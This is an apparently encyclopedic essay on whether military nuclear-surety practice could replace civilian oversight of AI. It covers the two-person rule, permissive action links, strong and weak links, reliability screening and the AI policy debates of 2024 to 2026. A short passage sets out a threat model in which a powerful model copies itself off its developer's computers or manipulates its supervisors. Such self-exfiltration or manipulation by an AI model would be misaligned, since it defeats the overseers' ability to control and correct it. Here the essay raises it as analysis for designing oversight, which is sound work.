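# Military safety culture and nuclear surety as a substitute for civilian oversight of AI

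## The claim that military safeguards could replace civilian AI regulators

Nuclear surety combines the safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons to prevent accidental detonation, theft and unauthorized use. The United States pursues it through hardware, written procedures and personnel selection. For example, the two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or critical part and requires two qualified people, each able to detect anything the other does wrong. The permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code.

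As artificial intelligence (AI) grew more capable in the 2020s, officials, executives and researchers began to compare it with nuclear weapons. Some concluded that the state should take custody of the most dangerous AI systems. A stronger claim is that military safeguards would make civilian regulators unnecessary. On this view, if the armed forces can look after warheads, they can look after AI, so no outside agency needs to license it, inspect it or shut it down.

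### The argument for substitution

The stronger claim, that military safeguards could replace civilian AI regulators, starts from the armed forces' nuclear safety record. Armed forces have held nuclear weapons since 1945, and no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation is known to have occurred while the weapons were being built, flown, stored or dismantled. A new AI regulator would have no safety record when it began.

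Several features of military institutions might help them repeat that success with AI. Armed forces do not depend on sales, so they can pay for safeguards that bring in no revenue. They train people to follow procedure and punish those who do not. They have long experience keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services, which matters because anyone can steal a trained AI model by copying the file that holds its "weights", the numbers that determine its behavior. A commander can also halt a program by order, without a court case or a year of rule-making.

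Private companies look weak on safety compared with the military. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares company, national and allied AI projects, points out that competition, shareholders and limited cash push companies to release systems quickly, and that companies do not bear all the harm they risk causing. It also finds pressure for speed in national projects, because governments expect an advantage from being first. The argument from incentives therefore favors the state over companies, but does not show that the state would be cautious enough.

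### Who has argued for government custody

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for this claim in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He suggested that the companies might work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, perhaps through a joint venture, and he did not expect them to be literally nationalized.

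He considered regulation but decided against it. Safety standards and careful evaluations might suit slow progress, he wrote, but once AI systems speed up AI research, the situation could change every week, and managing it would be "more like fighting a war". Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements looked ambiguous, while intelligence reports showed China racing ahead. He wanted "a sane chain of command" to make such decisions. Courts, laws and norms, such as generals refusing illegal orders, have checked government power for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies, in his account, collapsed when first tested.

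Nuclear weapons come up in this argument mainly in connection with who gives the orders. The protective measures Aschenbrenner describes (extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure facilities) are meant to prevent spying and theft. They do much less to show how a military project would avoid an accident or notice that its own system had gone wrong. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent, and thought its senior officials might need Senate confirmation because Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

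Harris and Harris (2025) took the nuclear model further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which drew on a year of research and more than 100 interviews, including with nuclear specialists. They proposed mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. They also noted that nuclear practice leaves open how many people should have to sign off on a major decision and how a project should validate the instructions that people type into a dangerous model. The operator of a nuclear weapon has very few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, whereas the user of an AI model can ask for almost anything. Harris and Harris therefore proposed supplementing the military model with legal protection for whistleblowers, an oversight team that speaks directly to the researchers, and the ability to halt development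 on evidence of a security breach or a control problem.

Official language has moved in the same direction. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Both phrases concern winning a race rather than safety.

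Company leaders have also spoken of nationalization. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had long thought that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive tasks) might go better as a government project, Futurism reported. Alex Karp, the head of the defense contractor Palantir, warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and snubs the military should expect the state to nationalize its technology.

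### Who doubts it

The first difficulty in repeating the nuclear experience with AI is that private companies build the leading systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable at which several participants said that the US government is not the main builder of these systems and cannot manage them through centralized secrecy or direct state control. With nuclear weapons, the government led the research and oversaw the safeguards. Gibbons cites a related point by two other analysts, that the nuclear field has nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful general-purpose tool.

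Government control of AI might also go further than necessary. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* discusses Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI secrets with the blueprints of bombers and submarines. Much of the supply chain for those weapons is private and open, and the military protects the sensitive part without owning the rest. If the same is true of AI, military safeguards could still cover military AI, but someone else would have to deal with everything outside it.

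Other critics think the military framing does harm. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, treating AI as a matter of national defense makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes state control altogether and sees the appeal to safety and security as a standard response to each new information technology.

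Some people who want state ownership of AI companies do not want the Pentagon in charge. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriating the industry and objects, among other things, that it is embedding itself in the security state.

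### What could go wrong with AI

Whether nuclear safeguards would help depends on the danger. One danger is an accident, meaning harm that nobody involved wanted, as when software that helps soldiers choose targets mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. The obvious counterpart in nuclear surety is an accidental detonation.

Theft and misuse of AI also have nuclear counterparts, since in both cases an outsider could steal a system or an insider could use it for a forbidden purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives help with novel biological weapons as an example of misuse, and adds that thieves could take a model's weights, or its own developers could misuse it, before any public release. The parallel is imperfect because a stolen warhead leaves a gap in the inventory, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

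The remaining danger is a system that acts against its operators' intent. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off the company's computers or manipulate the people who supervise it, possibly before its training is complete. Nuclear practice has little to offer here because nuclear weapons have no aims of their own. Iskander Rehman wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2025 that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that "might outfox its creators".

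Some nuclear rules might still be useful in an altered form. Harris and Harris suggest that no team member should be able to query a highly persuasive AI system alone. This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which a second person watches a colleague for sabotage or error. With a persuasive AI, the second person also has to notice how the AI is influencing the colleague, and may be under the same influence.

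### Why the question is already practical

Armed forces are already exempt from much of the civilian law on AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest such law, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. The Act's preamble justifies this mainly on the grounds that international law is the better framework for the conduct of war and that national security remains each member state's responsibility. If someone later uses a military system for policing or another civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defense.

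In the United States federal rules are thin even for civilian AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order of June 2026 rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day route for companies to show the government new models before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

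In a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that a single company should not set the rules and policies of the US military.

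He had a point, since no voter chose Anthropic. But the company's contract terms were among the few limits on military AI that came from outside the chain of command, and Toh and Mullins report that the Pentagon's deals with other firms appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Michael has since threatened export controls and other executive measures against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. He made the threat as a member of the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", which is under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Cairo Review calls the wider trend "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private while the government gains more say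 over what they release.

### Civilian control, civilian oversight and safety culture

Defenders of military custody often answer demands for civilian oversight by pointing to civilian control of the military. Civilian control means that elected and appointed civilians command the armed forces. Civilian oversight is review by a body outside the organization that builds or uses the technology, with access to information and the power to object to the work or stop it.

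Civilian control can exist without an independent check, as it does in the decision to launch US nuclear weapons. The president, an elected civilian, can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit this power where the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. She sees the same danger in the heads of AI companies, who decide alone whether to release a model. Moving a model from a chief executive's control to a defense secretary's would be an improvement because the secretary is publicly accountable, but the secretary would still be judging the safety of a project they wanted to succeed.

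Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the government should centralize AI development, but outlines an arrangement closer to oversight, in which Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block decisions such as training a new model. The board's independence would depend on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits by which an organization reports, discusses and acts on danger, especially when doing so takes time or reduces output. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, brought the term into use after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. Its 1991 definition gives safety "overriding priority". Military discipline can support these habits, because crews who follow checklists make fewer mistakes, but it can also work against them. An airman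 who has learned to carry out orders promptly may hesitate to report an unsafe order, or to report that his own unit failed an inspection it claims to have passed. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that misperception, bad incentives and organizational failings drove some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. He concludes that AI developers should look beyond technical fixes to the organizations that deploy the systems.

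### Five tests

Locks, rules, accident records and test programs are very different kinds of evidence. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Is the unwanted event clearly defined? For a warhead it is a nuclear detonation that no proper authority ordered. AI has no equally sharp definition, and no agreed level of tolerable risk either. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. An engineer can test a design against a number like that.

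2. Can someone outside the mission stop the work? The right to give advice is not enough. The person or body must be able to say no and make it hold against those who want the system delivered.

3. Does anyone inspect compliance? Inspectors need to see the work itself. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people, in government and in AI companies, that company policy teams filter what officials learn and that researchers who want to talk to the government may not do so.

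4. Do failures lead to change? An organization can record the same fault year after year. Panda concedes that the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens Americans who work with nuclear weapons, has had lapses, though he thinks its principle sound. What matters for this test is what the armed forces altered afterward.

5. Does all this survive secrecy, mission pressure and fear of a rival? Harris and Harris acknowledge that checks slow a project down and that security keeps information within a small group. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI race with China already serves to justify dropping established safety thresholds. Their own history complicates the point, because engineers drew up those thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry alone, then, does not make safety standards impossible. Secrecy may be harder to live with. In August 2026 the White House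 was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Nobody outside the arrangement could tell whether the measures worked.

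## What design documents show: locks and safety devices inside nuclear weapons

The armed forces' nuclear safety record comes partly from discipline and partly from hardware. The hardware is easier to examine because the US government has published general descriptions of it, though the engineers who build it wrote most of them. Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory in New Mexico, is responsible for the safety of American warheads as complete systems, and its staff have explained their reasoning in some detail.

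### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must detonate when the president orders it to and at no other time. Weapons engineers call this the always/never problem, and the two requirements conflict. The simplest way to prevent a detonation is to put a switch in the firing circuit that stays open until someone deliberately closes it, but a switch can fail to close. If it sticks open once in a thousand times, one ordered detonation in a thousand fails. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that in the late 1950s the Army objected to an extra safety switch in missile warheads for this reason.

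Engineers can ease the conflict between reliability and safety by separating the conditions in which a weapon has to work from those in which it does not. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, calls ordinary storage, transport and wartime use "normal environments", and aircraft crashes, fires, lightning strikes and bullet hits "abnormal environments". A weapon has to be both reliable and safe in normal environments but only safe in abnormal ones, where designers may let it break as long as it breaks harmlessly.

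Safety, unlike reliability, depends on how parts fail, so safety engineers prefer passive features, which need no power, sensor or alert operator. A metal barrier that blocks stray current is one example.

### The 1968 criteria

In 1968 Carl Walske set numerical standards for the requirement that nuclear weapons never detonate by accident. He chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the warheads. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, includes his text.

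| Situation | Unwanted event | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environment, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over the warhead's life |
| Abnormal environment, before the arming signal | Nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per accident or exposure |
| The high explosive goes off at one point | Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

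The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that governs the department's own work on warheads, keeps all three limits in force. The limits apply to each weapon separately. If each of 5,000 warheads exactly met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate in normal conditions would be about 1 in 200,000.

The accident limit is set on the assumption that an accident has already happened, so careful flying cannot make up for a weak design. Before 1968, according to Weaver, some agencies included the probability of the crash in their figures and others did not, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Anyone who wanted an equivalent limit for AI would have to settle the same questions first.

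The criteria also cover only faults in the weapon before the arming signal arrives, so they exclude a detonation that someone orders by mistake or causes on purpose. They do not limit the scattering of plutonium either, for which the government still had no numerical standard in 1990.

### Inside the warhead

In most warheads, conventional high explosive surrounds a plutonium core, the pit. To fire the weapon, an electrical system sets off the explosive so that it squeezes the pit evenly and starts a chain reaction. The explosive could go off by itself, or stray electricity could reach the detonators and fire the weapon just as an order would. In early weapons, the nuclear material stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use, which removed both dangers for most of the weapon's life. Designers gave up that protection in the late 1950s to improve readiness.

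One-point safety limits the nuclear energy a weapon can release if its explosive detonates by accident. A bullet, a fire or a crash would typically start the detonation at a single point, which pushes the pit to one side instead of squeezing it evenly. Designers must ensure that such a detonation almost never releases more nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT would. The weapon's basic design must meet this requirement without relying on a separate safety device.

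Calculations of one-point safety have been wrong before. The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that three-dimensional computer simulations, first possible in the late 1980s, showed that the older two-dimensional ones were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Some warheads in the stockpile carried a greater risk than their designers had believed. The panel also worried about accidents that the one-point criterion does not cover. If a rocket motor exploded while a crew was loading a missile onto a submarine, fragments might strike the explosive in several places at once. The Department of Energy still lists protection against detonation at several points as a research subject.

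Designers protect weapons from stray electricity with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, a scheme Sandia developed in 1972. They enclose the detonators and firing circuits in a metal barrier that keeps out lightning and power surges. The space inside is called the exclusion region. The barrier needs openings for the real arming signal so that the weapon can fire, and a strong link guards each opening.

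A strong link is a mechanical switch that keeps firing energy out until it receives one particular pattern of electrical pulses, called the unique signal because it is unlike anything an accident could produce. *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons*, a Sandia report, describes the signal's purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". Older arming switches responded to a plain 28-volt supply from the aircraft, so loose wires in a crash could arm the bomb. Modern designers avoid such ordinary signals. For example, Wolfgang (2012) writes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that they rule out 440-volt three-phase power because it is a common commercial supply.

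Damaged wiring may produce a steady voltage, a spike or a regular pulse, but it is very unlikely to produce a long, irregular sequence of two different signals. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) gives an example with 24 steps, which allows nearly 17 million different sequences. A strong link that receives the wrong pattern locks in the safe position.

Modern weapons typically have two strong links that need different patterns. A person has to enter one pattern, which the weapon does not store, so no internal fault can supply it. The other comes from sensors that detect the expected flight conditions, such as a missile's acceleration, so a warhead in a burning truck receives neither pattern.

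No switch survives every fire, however, so designers add a weak link. This is a part that the weapon cannot fire without, such as a capacitor, and that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links. Designers try to put it next to the strong links so that they are all exposed to the same heat and the weapon is disabled before the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock, because in a fire the ice cream melts long before the lock softens.

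He follows a simplified warhead through three situations. In ordinary storage, three switches stand between outside power and the detonators. Each may fail no more than once in 1,000, so the chance of all three failing is at most 1 in a billion. In a transport accident, a power line falls on the weapon and one switch is wrecked. The two remaining switches, both strong links, limit the chance to 1 in a million. In the third situation, fuel also catches fire. Once the strong links are hot enough, no one can guarantee they will work, so safety depends on the weak link having already failed.

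Engineers who design to general principles like these can protect a weapon against accidents that nobody foresaw, but only if the weapon has the devices. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of the US stockpile had the 1972 scheme. The House Armed Services Committee panel, which carried out an independent review at Congress's request, concluded that the rest did not meet the established criteria. The panel discussed individual weapons in a classified section, so the public learned the proportion but could not check it.

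An accident can still scatter plutonium without a nuclear detonation if the weapon's chemical explosive goes off. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely. By the panel's figures, an impact at about 100 miles per hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300. Current fire-resistant pits are designed to hold molten plutonium for several hours in an aircraft fuel fire at about 1,000 degrees Celsius. They may fail in the hotter flames of missile propellant, and they would fail if the explosive around them detonated, so they are useful mainly in weapons that also have insensitive explosive.

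Insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so it needs more weight and space. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. Using insensitive explosive would have meant giving up perhaps a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. The officials considered the safety gain minor because submarines operate far from populated areas. In 1990 the panel called for the decision to be reconsidered. The Department of Defense handbook still acknowledges that not every warhead has every available safety feature, because designers weigh safety against performance. It adds that all US warheads meet the numerical criteria.

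### How engineers justify one in a million

Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing alone. If engineers run *n* independent trials, each with probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Completing *n* trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a figure of 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and supporting 1 in a billion takes about three billion. Wolfgang points out that a test program would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, which is already more than anyone would make for the weapons themselves.

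The same arithmetic weakens the argument from the military's safety record. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Treated as 32 trials, they show only that the chance of detonation per accident is below about 9 percent. Even this is generous, since several of the early accidents involved weapons with no nuclear material inside. The record is consistent with a risk of 1 in a million per accident, but a risk of 1 in 100 would also produce no detonations in 32 accidents about 72 percent of the time. Telling these risks apart requires looking at how the weapons work.

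Engineers therefore divide the problem into parts whose physics they understand, rather than trying to show that a whole warhead would survive a million crashes. They show that a capacitor stops working at a known temperature and that a steel switch still holds at a higher temperature. They test components and whole systems, use the results to correct their computer models, and run the models on a wide range of accidents. The 1990 panel accepted that tests and analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would hold in more than 999 cases out of 1,000. If two such links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than 1 in a million.

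The panel still thought it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon met such a limit. It wanted those who called a system safe to prove it, and it recommended "red teams", independent of the designers, to look for dangers the designers had missed. The one-in-a-million figure is thus reached by argument, and is only as reliable as the physics and the list of accidents behind it.

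Developers of AI models have much less physics to argue from. An engineer can measure the temperature at which a capacitor fails, but a trained model has no comparable property from which its developers could predict which request will make it misbehave. They learn how it behaves largely by testing it, so the 3/*n* limit applies fully to them. Ten thousand trials without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for requests like those in the test, and that rate would still allow 300 failures in a million uses.

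### When two locks fail together

Multiplying the two strong links' failure probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently. Even a small overlap makes the result far too low. If each link fails 1 time in 1,000, and 5 percent of those failures come from a shared cause that defeats both links, then both fail about 1 time in 20,000, rather than the 1 in a million that multiplying gives.

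- The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.
- The probability that both links fail for separate reasons is 0.00095 × 0.00095, or roughly 0.0000009.
- The total is about 0.000051, which is still about 1 in 20,000.

This is about fifty times worse than the 1 in a million that independent links would give, and better parts only partly fix the problem. If each link failed only 1 time in 10,000, with the same 5 percent overlap, the pair would fail about 1 time in 200,000, compared with 1 time in 100 million for independent links. A third link would add almost no protection if the shared cause defeated it too.

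In a common-cause failure, a single event or error makes several parts fail, though not necessarily in the same way. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, imagines a lightning strike that shorts one part, melts another, sets a third on fire and moves a fourth into an unsafe position. People can also cause such failures, as when a maintenance worker following a faulty procedure leaves three identical valves open.

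Designers try to make safeguards independent by making them different. They can use different materials and kinds of energy, place the devices apart or at different angles, have them operate at different times, or assign them to separate design teams. Brewer suggests checking whether changing the signal that opens one safeguard would require a change to the other. If so, the two may have something in common that could let an accident defeat both.

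Where accidents are rare, there are too few data to verify that two events are independent, so calling them independent is partly a matter of judgment. In his earlier presentation, Brewer warns that people tend to overestimate how independent their backup safeguards are. One reason is that an inspector who trusts a colleague looks less carefully, so the second check catches fewer errors than its designer assumed. Extra safeguards can also encourage people to work faster or take more risks.

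### Permissive action links

A strong link responds to the right pattern whoever sends it. It prevents accidents but does little against a thief or a rebellious crew with the right equipment. The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on arming, is meant to stop them. Depending on the system, it may also block launch.

The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a privately run reference site, lists the main versions of these locks by letter. The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks. Category A used a four-digit electromechanical switch, and category B added a way to enter the code from the aircraft. Category C used a six-digit code. Category D accepts several six-digit codes, which lets commanders unlock some weapons and not others, and category F accepts several twelve-digit codes.

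Four-digit codes allow 10,000 combinations, six-digit codes a million and twelve-digit codes a trillion. Later versions have a limited-try feature, which locks the device after too many wrong codes. Without it, a four-digit code would be a poor defense against a patient thief. If a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

Nuclear weapons have other protections besides permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks. A command disablement system lets people ruin essential parts of a warhead without detonating it, and an active protection system does this automatically when it senses tampering. These defenses, and a PAL's limit on wrong codes, work because the thief has only one warhead and it can disable itself. Someone who stole an AI model could make copies and attack them one after another.

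Even so, the government does not treat a PAL as an absolute barrier. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its nuclear safety manual, describes PALs as a way to "delay" unauthorized acts while allowing authorized use. The Department of Energy tells its researchers to pursue technology that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon, which suggests that not all existing devices achieve this. It classifies the delay times it requires, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are long enough.

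Some weapons rely on controls elsewhere in the system. Missile and bomber crews need a code from outside before they can launch or arm their weapons. In 1990 the Drell panel noted that crews on the Navy's ballistic missile submarines were an exception, because they needed outside authority to launch but no outside information to make a launch physically possible. The Department of Defense handbook now says that submarine crews also need a code from outside.

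A PAL is no check on whether an order is wise, since it accepts the right code even from a president who has misread a radar warning. It also protects less once a war has begun. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that American controls concentrate on preventing use before the president authorizes it, and that PALs are there to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. It adds that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, because commanders need flexibility to fight and that flexibility loosens control.

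A lock also helps little if someone has tampered with it at the factory. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires cybersecurity from design through production and maintenance, and protection against malicious components in the supply chain that could override use control. It also requires protection against sabotage that would stop a weapon from working when the president orders its use, which is the "always" half of the problem. To guard against people who hold valid codes or build the locks, the government has to rely on rules about whom it trusts near a weapon and who must watch them.

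## What written rules show: two people, screened crews, inspections and a second department

The government's rules for people who work around nuclear weapons are based on four short surety standards that date from 1960. Most of these rules are public, so an outsider can check what they require. The accident record is better evidence of whether crews obey them.

### The four surety standards

For more than sixty years the standards called for measures to:

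- prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident, or after an aircrew jettisons it;
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without emergency war orders or direction from a competent authority;
- prevent anyone from doing so by mistake, in normal conditions or in any credible abnormal ones;
- ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons.

In December 2024 the Department of Defense reissued its nuclear surety standards in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The wording on accidents, deliberate acts and mistakes stayed the same. The loose demand for "adequate security" became a duty to prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized arming, launch or release. In the announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*,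 the acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum acknowledged that the standards had "not substantively changed since they were developed in 1960". The department made the change because it is replacing Cold War equipment with digital equipment, which hackers can attack. It delayed the new wording until it had issued new implementing rules and the services had revised their own.

More detailed Air Force rules had covered software long before. Under a procedure called nuclear safety cross-check analysis, an organization independent of the software's developer searched critical code for faults that could contribute to an unauthorized launch or send a weapon to the wrong place (Air Force, 1997). Checkers can do this when programmers have written out each step the software takes, but nobody can yet read a trained AI model's weights in the same way.

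The standards call for "positive measures" without naming any particular device. These are design features, safeguards and procedures whose express purpose is to keep weapons safe, secure and under control. The Air Force gave a permissive action link (PAL) as a specific example and a certified firefighting service at an air base as a general one. No such measure is perfect, and the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

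The Department of Energy sets a stricter test for its own work on warheads, such as assembling and dismantling them. Every credible chain of events that could end in an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the high explosive must be covered by two independent positive measures, each able to stop it alone. If staff cannot provide the second, a senior official has to approve the work. The department prefers to remove the hazard, then to use engineered barriers, and relies on procedures only where engineering cannot do the job. The two-person rule is a procedure, so it ranks among the weaker protections.

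### Two people, each able to catch the other

The two-person rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with components that the military service has designated, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized steps in the task and know the safety and security requirements that apply to it.

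Rank and a security clearance are therefore not enough to qualify someone as the second person. A guard who has never serviced a bomb cannot fill that role while a technician services one, because he would not recognize a wrong step. Anyone with physical access to a weapon must also have passed the reliability screening described below. The Air Force's version of the two-person rule covered whole areas, called no-lone zones, that contained a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a certified critical component.

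Two people whose background investigations are still incomplete may not work together as a pair. Anyone the Department of Energy has briefed on how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards and detonate it may not join a two-person team with access to that weapon.

The two-person rule differs from the two keys in a missile launch center, though people often confuse them. In the launch center, two officers must consent by turning their keys together, and the equipment prevents a launch if either refuses. Under the two-person rule, one technician may do all the work while the other watches, and nothing physical stops the work if the watcher is tired, distracted or reluctant to challenge a friend. The Air Force had a separate term, "nuclear consent function", for a deliberate act that puts the unlocking and prearming of a weapon under two-person control.

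It also accounted for the possibility that both members of a pair were disloyal. Where designers divided a launch function between different components, a procedure called split-handling kept any one pair from getting access to all of them. A second procedure, split-knowledge, did the same for the information in a critical component.

The two-person rule works best when the work can be checked against a written procedure. Nuclear technicians follow step-by-step manuals, so the second person can see when a colleague skips a step. Someone reviewing an AI model's output usually has no such manual and must judge whether the answer is right. Two reviewers, human or AI, may also miss the same errors.

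Crews may also depart from this and other safety rules in an emergency, which the Department of Defense defines to include combat. Even then, nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### Screening the people

A second person adds little protection if both people are unreliable. The Personnel Reliability Program, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), is meant to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. It sorts jobs by access and technical knowledge. People with both, such as missile crews and pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft, hold "critical" positions. Those with access but no technical knowledge, such as crane operators, hold "controlled" positions. A unit's cooks and clerks have no access and are outside the program.

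Before a candidate starts, a certifying official reviews their background investigation and personnel file and interviews them in person. Medical staff review their health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. Critical positions require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and controlled positions require eligibility for Secret. Candidates must also show the potential to do the job well and have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The attitude requirement keeps out people who might refuse to act, but it may also discourage people inclined to question how their unit works.

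Screening continues for as long as the person holds the job. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and certifying officials must observe their people often. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police and credit records, and must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Officials consider debt because someone short of money may be open to bribery. The Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires certified military personnel to take a drug test every calendar year.

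Officials can remove a person from nuclear duty in two ways. Suspension lasts up to three months at first, and a year at most, without any finding that the person is unfit. Taking a strong painkiller or having a death in the family can be reason enough. Decertification is for people who no longer meet the standard, and is mandatory for, among others, anyone who has sold illegal drugs or lost their security clearance. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, a more senior official reviews the case, and the decision becomes part of the person's permanent record.

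In an instruction it has since replaced, the Department of Defense (2012) described removal from the program as "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action". This supports safety culture because people are more willing to report their own insomnia or drinking if they won't be punished for it. If someone confidentially reports a sexual assault, a medical officer can recommend suspending them without telling the certifying official about the assault. Still, a permanent record may feel like a punishment, so crew members who expect such a record have a reason to keep quiet.

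A weakness of the program is that the commander who alone answers for whether people are fit for duty also needs enough certified people to carry out the mission. The Air Force revised its version in 2024 so that officials could make these decisions "more efficiently according to the nuclear mission", and it invited commanders to report any part that got in the mission's way. Cutting needless paperwork is reasonable, but the Air Force did not also invite them to report parts that were too lax. War would add to the pressure on commanders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Security*, a 1996 manual chapter that the department later cancelled, stated that following the program's procedures in wartime "may be impractical", although their intent would still apply.

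### One missile, from study to inspection

When the Air Force develops a new nuclear cruise missile, it convenes a Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group under the Department of Defense's safety manual. The first group meets before full-scale engineering starts, while design changes are still cheap, and another meets before the missile enters service. The Air Force picks the chair, normally a colonel or a civilian of equal grade. The other members come from the Air Force, Strategic Command, which plans for nuclear war, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and, by agreement, the Department of Energy. No member may have direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the missile.

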